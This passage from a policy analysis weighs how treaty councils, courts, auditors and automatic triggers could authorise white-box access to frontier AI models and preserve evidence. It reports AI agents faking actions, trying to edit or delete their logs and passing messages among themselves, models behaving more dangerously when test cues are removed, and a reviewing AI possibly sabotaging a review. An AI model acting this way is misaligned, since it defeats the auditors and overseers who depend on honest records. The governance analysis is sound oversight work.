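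Under an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two new reactors. The deal allowed it to put off inspection of the disputed sites until construction of the reactors was well advanced. Nobody finished the reactors, and the inspectors never got into the sites. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

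The Board does not deserve all the blame for this. It took a clear position 16 days after the request, quicker than the International Criminal Court has ever been, and the pressure that followed helped to produce a freeze that lasted about eight years. But the freeze came from a bargain between two governments, and giving up the inspection was one of the concessions. An AI company's government could similarly offer to pause a model's release if the council dropped its demand to look inside the model.

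The Board could look at photographs of a building being buried and judge for itself. But a foreign intelligence service would probably learn about a hidden model from an informant or by hacking, and evidence from either is hard to show to diplomats. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the test-ban treaty, some governments wanted to forbid inspection requests based on national intelligence because they thought countries with better satellites would use it selectively. The United States insisted on allowing it, and the final text permits requests based on technical intelligence, the treaty's own monitoring stations, or both.

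Informants may matter more for AI than satellites do. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the IAEA discovered covert nuclear work in Iraq and Iran partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Both of MIRI's drafts would protect people who report violations and offer them asylum. This seems wise, because an engineer who has read a model's logs could give a council better grounds for a vote than a satellite photograph of a data centre could.

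### What governments can add

The main argument for a council is that states would accept it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate because nearly every country has joined its system by treaty, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. A government that helped write the rules and can win a seat on the council has less reason to treat inspectors as foreign agents. That government can also use its police and courts to make a company comply, which a private arbiter in another country cannot do.

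A council can also do more about a refusal. In grave and urgent cases, the chemical council must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that serious or repeated violations of an AI agreement could lead to export controls and the loss of shared computing power. Those penalties could hurt frontier developers, which need enormous numbers of chips. MIRI's councils could order a country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

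But in Scher and colleagues' version, the consensus rule applies to findings of violation as well, so the United States or China could block any response against itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes the same weakness in the nuclear system, where countries with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies. A frustrated member might then act alone. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days, hoping that countries will wait for the council's ruling before acting to protect themselves, but rivals of the United States or China have little reason to wait for a council that can't rule against either.

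Syria's case shows that formal penalties may achieve little. OPCW members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, according to the think tank FDD (2025), but the important change came after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let OPCW teams visit nine sites in the first half of 2025. Syria regained its vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

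The comparison with nuclear inspections may also not hold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that nuclear inspectors work with measurable quantities, and argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without this basis for reliable findings. Governments agree on what a gram of undeclared plutonium means, but they could disagree about a probe that detects signs of deception in 16% of test conversations. Council members who lack their own experts would then be tempted to believe whichever side they were allied with.

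### Leaks, warnings and unpaid bills

A council also lets more people see the evidence. Under the chemical convention, the inspectors' final report goes to every member state. The requesting country can ask to send an observer, whom the inspected state should normally accept. In an AI inspection, the observer might come from the home country of the developer's main competitor. An AI treaty should exclude observers and give the council findings rather than raw data.

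*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests limiting what people see by having an AI system screen a developer's code and experiment logs for banned research and report only what bears on compliance. The paper acknowledges that inspectors would need to check that the right review happened every time, and that the reviewing AI could be tricked or could itself sabotage the review. It also proposes full-time auditors inside the riskiest organisations. Resident auditors seem more promising for white-box work, because only a few vetted people would see the secrets and they would have access without anyone first having to make an accusation.

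Warning time is harder to fix. Under the test-ban treaty, the accused state learns of an inspection request within six hours, but inspectors may arrive as late as six days after it. Under the chemical convention, notice can be as short as 12 hours before the team lands, but the state then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors into the site, which makes about five days in total. At the 5% daily rate of loss used earlier, 77% of the expected benefit would remain after five days, but that rate didn't account for a developer racing to destroy evidence. A warned developer could delete a model within minutes, or swap it for a cleaner one. MIRI's 24 hours are an improvement, but they start only after the council has debated the case, possibly with the accused present.

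A preservation order would help only if inspectors could tell whether the developer had obeyed it. Developers could file a digital fingerprint of each model's weights with the secretariat in advance. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, but altered weights would produce a different one, so inspectors could check that they were looking at the right model. A fingerprint wouldn't help with a model the developer had never declared.

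Governments can also weaken an inspectorate by withholding their contributions. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Under the convention, a state loses its vote only once it owes two full years of contributions. Under the same rule, a large contributor to an AI agency could withhold its money for well over a year and still vote on every inspection. White-box work needs expensive staff and computing power, so a funding shortage would affect it early.

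### How a council does on the four tests

On paper, a council can decide in twelve hours or four days, which compares well with anything a court or panel could manage. In practice, most of the delay comes before the request, while governments decide whether they dare to make one, and after the vote if the state refuses. Setting up the system takes even longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections as a long-term goal for an international AI agency and notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

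A company would struggle to win over 41 governments, but it may need only its own. According to the same paper, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets. The US government rejected the proposed inspection system in 2001, and the convention still has none. Lobbying may not have been the decisive reason. But a developer whose government sees it as a strategic asset doesn't have to promise anyone a job to get its support, because their interests already overlap. Governments with AI companies may also support an inspection to learn a rival's secrets, so capture can lead to inspections as well as block them.

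Political blocking is the worst result of leaving the decision to the council, and the voting rule affects the stage at which it happens. If the council decides by consensus, the accused state can veto a request for access. If a request needs enough votes in favour, the state's allies can help block it by abstaining. Neither tactic works if access goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, but the accused state can still discourage other states from making requests. The World Bank's directors stopped blocking investigations once they agreed not to judge the merits of each case, and an AI council could agree to treat requests from its own inspectors the same way. Even then, a state could refuse to let inspectors in or leave the treaty.

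Accountability also depends on the voting rule. The council can stop a chemical weapons inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or out of scope, so the Conference can later ask whether that view was reasonable. When the council must instead vote to approve an inspection, a member can withhold support without a reason, and with dozens of governments involved, each can say that its vote made no difference. Publishing the votes with a short written reason for each would help a little. Neither treaty requires a government to explain why it never requested an inspection.

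A council is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether one auditor may look at two layers of one model. It would be better suited to responding when a state refuses to carry out someone else's decision, since only governments can impose sanctions on that state or deny it chips.

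## Dividing the decision between several bodies

A public auditor can act fast but may search without good cause, while a judge may weigh a request carefully but rule after the evidence has gone. Several bodies could share the decision, and a hypothetical case shows why that might be better.

On a Monday, an auditor with black-box access reports that a model gave dangerous help in 10 of 100 test conversations, and in 21 after the auditor rewrote them to remove signs of testing, such as made-up company names. The auditor asks for the model's activations, to find out whether it recognises tests, and for a copy of its weights, to retrain it and see what other behaviour appears. The developer refuses both and plans to delete this checkpoint on Saturday because a newer version has replaced it.

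### Five days, four routes

If the auditor is the European Commission and the model is on sale in the EU, access before Saturday is legally possible. The AI Office would have to consult the AI Board first, probably by email, since the Board's next meeting could be months away. The Commission sets the deadline in its access decision, but under its implementing regulation a time limit starts on the next working day. A one-day limit would therefore expire on Friday if the decision arrived on Thursday, but not until Monday if it arrived on Friday. The Commission announced no access order in its first four months with this power, so one within four days seems unlikely. A private auditor could only record the refusal in its report.

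An arbitrator can help if the contract provides for one. Even an emergency arbitrator under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules has 15 days to make an order, which could be ten days too late. A sensible arbitrator would tell the developer within a day or two to keep the checkpoint, but if the developer deleted it anyway, no court could restore it. The EU's scientific panel would be slower, because an alert would need 31 votes and the AI Office would then have two weeks to choose its next step.

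No court has the job of ruling on white-box access. If one did, and it handled urgent cases as Britain's Judicial Commissioners do, an official could authorise access first and a judge would confirm or cancel it within three working days. An ordinary request would probably take a week or two, so the judge would need to order the developer to keep the checkpoint in the meantime. In today's courts, a private auditor would first need grounds to sue, and a contract that promises only query access doesn't provide them.

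The speed of a treaty council depends on which treaty it copies. Under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council would have only 12 hours to stop an inspection, but the host country could keep the inspectors outside until about Saturday, the day of the deletion. A government would also have to make the accusation, and none is known to have done so under the convention in 29 years. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, and officials could search everyone leaving the site until it opened. But the draft sets no deadline for the approval, and the searches would not stop an engineer from deleting a checkpoint from inside the building.

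### Keep the model now, decide on access later

Getting access by Saturday is difficult on every route, but stopping the deletion requires only one quick decision. Whoever can act fastest, usually the auditor, could make that decision while a slower body considers access.

The European Commission already does something like this under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it ordered the platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok produced sexual images of women and children. According to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, this extended one from the previous year about X's algorithms and illegal content. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive and reports that the Commission had not yet opened an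 investigation into Grok. The Commission therefore didn't have to prove anything against X before protecting the evidence.

The AI Act contains no equally clear power to order preservation. The European Commission's urgent interim measures might cover it, but they require an apparent breach of the Act, and deleting an old checkpoint isn't obviously a breach. Adding an express power would be a small and useful amendment.

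Preserving a model burdens the developer much less than disclosing it. Disclosure shows the model to new people, who can't unlearn what they see and might leak it. A preserved file stays under the developer's encryption, and the developer can delete it if the request fails. A checkpoint with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The extra data needed to resume training could multiply that several times, but storage would still cost very little compared with training the model. A weak suspicion is therefore enough to justify a preservation order.

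Logs are harder to preserve because some contain personal data that privacy law requires the developer to delete. An order limited to records of tests and internal runs would avoid most of this problem. Keeping a dangerous model also leaves it open to theft. The developer could reduce that risk by encrypting the checkpoint and taking it out of use, as OpenAI did with the main model from the Hugging Face attack.

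The order would have to cover the test environment and the training data as well as the model checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR would also welcome experiments that retrain a model without part of its training data.

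A developer can destroy evidence without meaning to hide it. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal software repository where they had been leaving messages for one another. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. METR later saw only one transcript from before that date. The switch was reasonable security practice, and it happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask for a preservation order. A standing duty to copy records before wiping them, whenever a developer investigates its own agents, would have preserved the messages.

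The agents were also a threat to the evidence. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked as small experiments, and many agents aimed to edit or delete their logs. METR found no case in which they had succeeded but couldn't rule it out. The preserved copy should therefore be stored where the model can't write to it.

### Start looking, then justify it

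A preservation order doesn't help if the model is about to go on sale, or if the developer's staff already rely on it. In those cases the auditor may need to inspect the model before anyone has ruled on the access request. Provisional access would let the auditor start work on the developer's servers at once, and a reviewer would decide within a few days whether the work may continue, much as judges review emergency surveillance. If waiting a week would do no harm, a preservation order is enough and the auditor should wait for the ruling.

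The reviewer should judge the auditor's request as written, without seeing what the auditor has found since. If the auditor has found a hidden objective, almost any reviewer will conclude that the suspicion was reasonable, even if it was a lucky guess. If the auditor has found nothing, hindsight may make the auditor look reckless. Sealing the results until the reviewer rules would deal with both problems, with an exception for results that reveal an immediate danger.

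The reviewer also needs to know what the auditor did, which may conflict with the European Commission's power to make a developer switch off logging during an evaluation. A sealed log that only the reviewer could open would keep the tests secret and still show whether the auditor stayed within the request.

The hardest question is what to do with the findings if the reviewer rules against the auditor. If the auditor can keep and use them all, it has little reason to care about the review. If everyone must ignore them, a regulator could know that a model will help to build a weapon and be unable to act. A better rule would require the auditor to delete its raw data and bar it from using the findings to fine the developer or justify a wider search, but still require it to report a serious danger to whoever can stop a release.

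Developers could fairly object that this rewards a search that should never have happened. The auditor must therefore face some penalty. For example, two adverse rulings within a year could suspend its right to provisional access for six months, during which it would need approval before each search.

### Draw the line at what leaves the building

In the Monday case the auditor asked for activations and weights, and the same body doesn't have to decide both requests. The auditor could authorise its own supervised access to the activations, and a panel or judge could decide later whether it should get a copy of the weights. By then the panel or judge would know what the activations had shown. Often the auditor would no longer need the copy, especially if it could retrain the model on the developer's servers.

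Dividing the decision by type of data is riskier than it looks, because an auditor can use activations to work out weights. Many steps inside a language model multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to give another list, *y*. If *x* has 8,192 entries, each row of *W* has 8,192 unknown weights. Every word fragment the model processes gives one equation for each row, so 8,192 sufficiently different fragments, or about a dozen pages of text, are in principle enough to solve for the whole grid. An auditor who could take home the values of *x* and *y* could therefore reconstruct that step's weights with school algebra, apart from rounding errors, even if no judge had approved the release of any weights.

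It would therefore be safer to base the division on what data the auditor takes off the developer's servers. The auditor could authorise any analysis that runs on those servers and sends out only summaries, such as a probe's scores. The panel or judge would have to authorise any export of weights or of raw activations in bulk. The developer and auditor would still disagree about some cases, such as whether a detailed chart counts as a summary. A panel member on call could settle these disputes in a day, because they concern only which body decides.

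### One approval or two

When two bodies share a decision, the law can require both to approve a request or let either approve it alone. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) calls the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy, and compares them for organisations that choose between good and bad projects.

Suppose each of two authorisers approves 90% of justified requests for access and 20% of unjustified ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of justified requests and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of unjustified ones succeed. If either can approve alone, a request fails only when both refuse it. This happens to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of justified requests and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of unjustified ones, so 99% of justified requests and 36% of unjustified ones succeed.

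Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, also notes. Take 100 justified and 100 unjustified requests. Requiring both approvals instead of either one refuses 18 more justified requests and 32 more unjustified ones. Requiring both is therefore better unless a wrong refusal does more than 32/18, or about 1.8, times as much harm as a wrong grant. If only one request in ten is justified, that threshold rises to 16 times. Requiring both therefore makes sense for handing over weights, and letting either approve makes sense for supervised work, where a wrong grant does little harm. On errors alone, a single authoriser never beats the better of these two rules, although it is cheaper and faster.

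Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also consider delay. It is longest when every body must approve and they decide one after another, and shortest when they decide simultaneously. If two bodies take five days each, deciding in sequence takes ten. At the 5% daily loss of evidence used earlier, 60% of the expected benefit would survive ten days, compared with 77% after five. But deciding in sequence saves work, because the second body never sees the requests the first refused. With equal numbers of justified and unjustified requests, the second body would read 55 of every 100. A preservation order makes the longer delay more tolerable.

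Extra bodies reduce mistakes but can't eliminate them. Sah and Stiglitz point out that perfect decisions would take an unlimited number of evaluations. They also observe that each person's role matters less as a decision needs more people's approval. That would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a wrong refusal.

The arithmetic also assumes that every authoriser is trying to decide correctly and only sometimes misjudges. A captured or politically controlled authoriser may refuse everything. If both authorisers must approve, this cuts the success rate of justified requests from 81% to zero, but if either can approve, the honest one still lets through 90%. An authoriser who approves everything does more damage when either can approve, because every unjustified request then succeeds. The choice of rule should therefore depend partly on whether a bad authoriser is more likely to refuse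 everything or approve everything.

Two authorisers are also unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they may read the same file from the same auditor, consult the same few experts and share a fear of leaks. Suppose the second authoriser copies the first one's decision half the time and otherwise decides independently. Each cell in the table gives the share of justified requests approved, followed by the share of unjustified requests approved.

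| Rule | Independent | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 81% and 4% | 85.5% and 12% | 90% and 20% |
| Either can approve | 99% and 36% | 94.5% and 28% | 90% and 20% |

If the second authoriser copies some of the first's decisions, requiring both approvals lets through three times as many unjustified requests as it would if the two decided independently. If the second copies every decision, requiring its approval adds expense without stopping any more unjustified requests.

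Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared mistakes in 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. On a scale from 0 (no shared error) to 1 (complete overlap), pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6, while repeated votes by the same model typically scored 1.00. Li and Hai also show that if all voters misjudge bad cases in the same way, a unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it seems. An auditor's exaggerated request might mislead two panels in this way.

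These figures come from AI models answering test questions, so they are weak evidence of how a judge and a panel would err. They are more directly relevant if authorisers use AI to read the evidence, as they probably will when there are more than a thousand long transcripts. METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis and found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. Two authorisers who used that model could make the same mistake, so the second authoriser should use a different model and read some of the raw transcripts directly.

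### When the first route is blocked

A second authoriser can decide requests that the first never decides. Suppose politics blocks 30% of requests to the first authoriser, which approves 90% of the justified requests it decides and 20% of the unjustified ones. Only 63% of justified requests then succeed. If blocked requests go to a second authoriser that has the same approval rates and is never blocked, 90% of justified requests and 20% of unjustified ones succeed. If the auditor can also try the second authoriser after an ordinary refusal, about 96% of justified requests succeed, but so do 31% of unjustified ones.

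The second route should therefore open when the first body misses its deadline, has too few members to decide, or refuses for a reason outside its mandate. A refusal based on the evidence should go to appeal, where the auditor must show that the first decision was wrong. Otherwise auditors will treat every refusal as a reason to try elsewhere.

A second route to white-box access helps only if the people who control the first can't block it. After an alert from the EU's scientific panel, the AI Office still decides whether to evaluate the model under the European Commission's Article 92 powers, so an alert doesn't solve the problem if the office is holding back for fear of tariffs. A court that could order the evaluation when the office missed its deadline would provide a route the office couldn't block.

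Export controls, like the American order that denied ENISA access to Mythos, are harder to avoid. An American evaluator might have run ENISA's tests and sent back the results, if the order allowed that. A treaty, or an agreement between evaluators, could arrange such substitutes before anyone knows which government will object.

### A rule instead of a vote

The last option is for governments, or a developer and its auditor, to agree in advance which findings give the auditor which kinds of access. For the Monday case, the rule might be that the auditor can examine activations on the developer's servers if the rate of dangerous help rises by at least ten percentage points when signs of testing are removed. The rise was 11 points, so the auditor could start on Tuesday. There would be no vote, so a government couldn't block the request by abstaining or leaving a seat empty.

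Arms control has long used standing permission of this kind. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked departing trucks for banned missiles, without needing a new accusation each time. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) draws on this history for an AI treaty. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015, and distinguishes inspection by other states, by organisations that a treaty creates, and by existing organisations. In treaties between two countries, states inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, international organisations did the inspecting in 47% of the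 mechanisms, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. These organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

*Who Watches?*, a companion analysis by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, looks at the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements. International organisations ran only 21% of all the mechanisms, but nine of the 13 for challenging a suspected violation. They tended to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other got closer access to particular items. White-box work resembles this closer access, so a new international AI organisation couldn't simply copy the access terms of older ones.

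Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. They argue that states don't use formal challenges when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) also lists automatic inspections among the features that affect how credibly a treaty deters cheating.

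The historical figures describe what treaties allow. They don't show which inspections caught cheats or what would happen if a computer triggered inspections. The proposal comes from a short research exercise and rests more on the long disuse of challenge inspections than on the percentages. Its triggers detect large amounts of computing, which would justify a visit to a data centre, but they would have detected nothing odd in the Monday case, where the warning sign was the model's behaviour.

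A behavioural trigger is easier to game, because an auditor could keep testing until chance produced a large enough gap in behaviour between conversations with and without signs of testing. If a model gives dangerous help 10% of the time in both, a comparison of 100 conversations of each kind will show a rise of ten percentage points or more about 1.3% of the time. An auditor testing 50 unrelated kinds of behaviour this way would have about a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. The rule should require a second team to repeat the test with, say, 1,000 fresh conversations of each kind, because a gap of that size would then almost never arise by chance.

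Developers can also game the threshold, by training a model until the gap is nine points, just below it. The pollution readings in Gujarat that fell just below the legal limit show how this might look. Keeping the test conversations secret would make this harder, though everyone who agreed to the threshold would have to know it. Under a computing trigger, a developer could split one training run between several data centres so that none looked unusual.

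Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also make real increases harder to detect. A threshold of 15 percentage points would cut the false alarm rate from 1.3% to about 0.03% per comparison. But if the model's true rates were 10% and 21%, the auditor's chance of meeting the threshold would fall from about 62% to about 25%. The result also depends on whether the rule measures the absolute or the relative increase. The rise in covert actions in Apollo's o3 experiment, from 13.2% to 24.2%, would satisfy a rule requiring a rise of ten percentage points but not one requiring the rate to double.

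The parties would also still argue, but about whether the auditor had met the trigger. In the Monday case, the developer could reduce the gap to nine points by showing that just two of the 21 replies classed as dangerous were harmless. Whoever rules on those two replies in effect becomes the authoriser. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. Still, a referee classifying two replies has a much smaller job than a council deciding whether to inspect, and could reasonably finish it in a day.

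A fixed rule will also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures have largely lasted since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. If revising the threshold requires a vote of all member states, the governments that would have blocked an inspection can block the revision. A technical committee could instead propose new thresholds that take effect unless enough members vote against them. Governments and developers would then have good reason to lobby the committee, but they would have to do so before knowing which model the new thresholds would cover.
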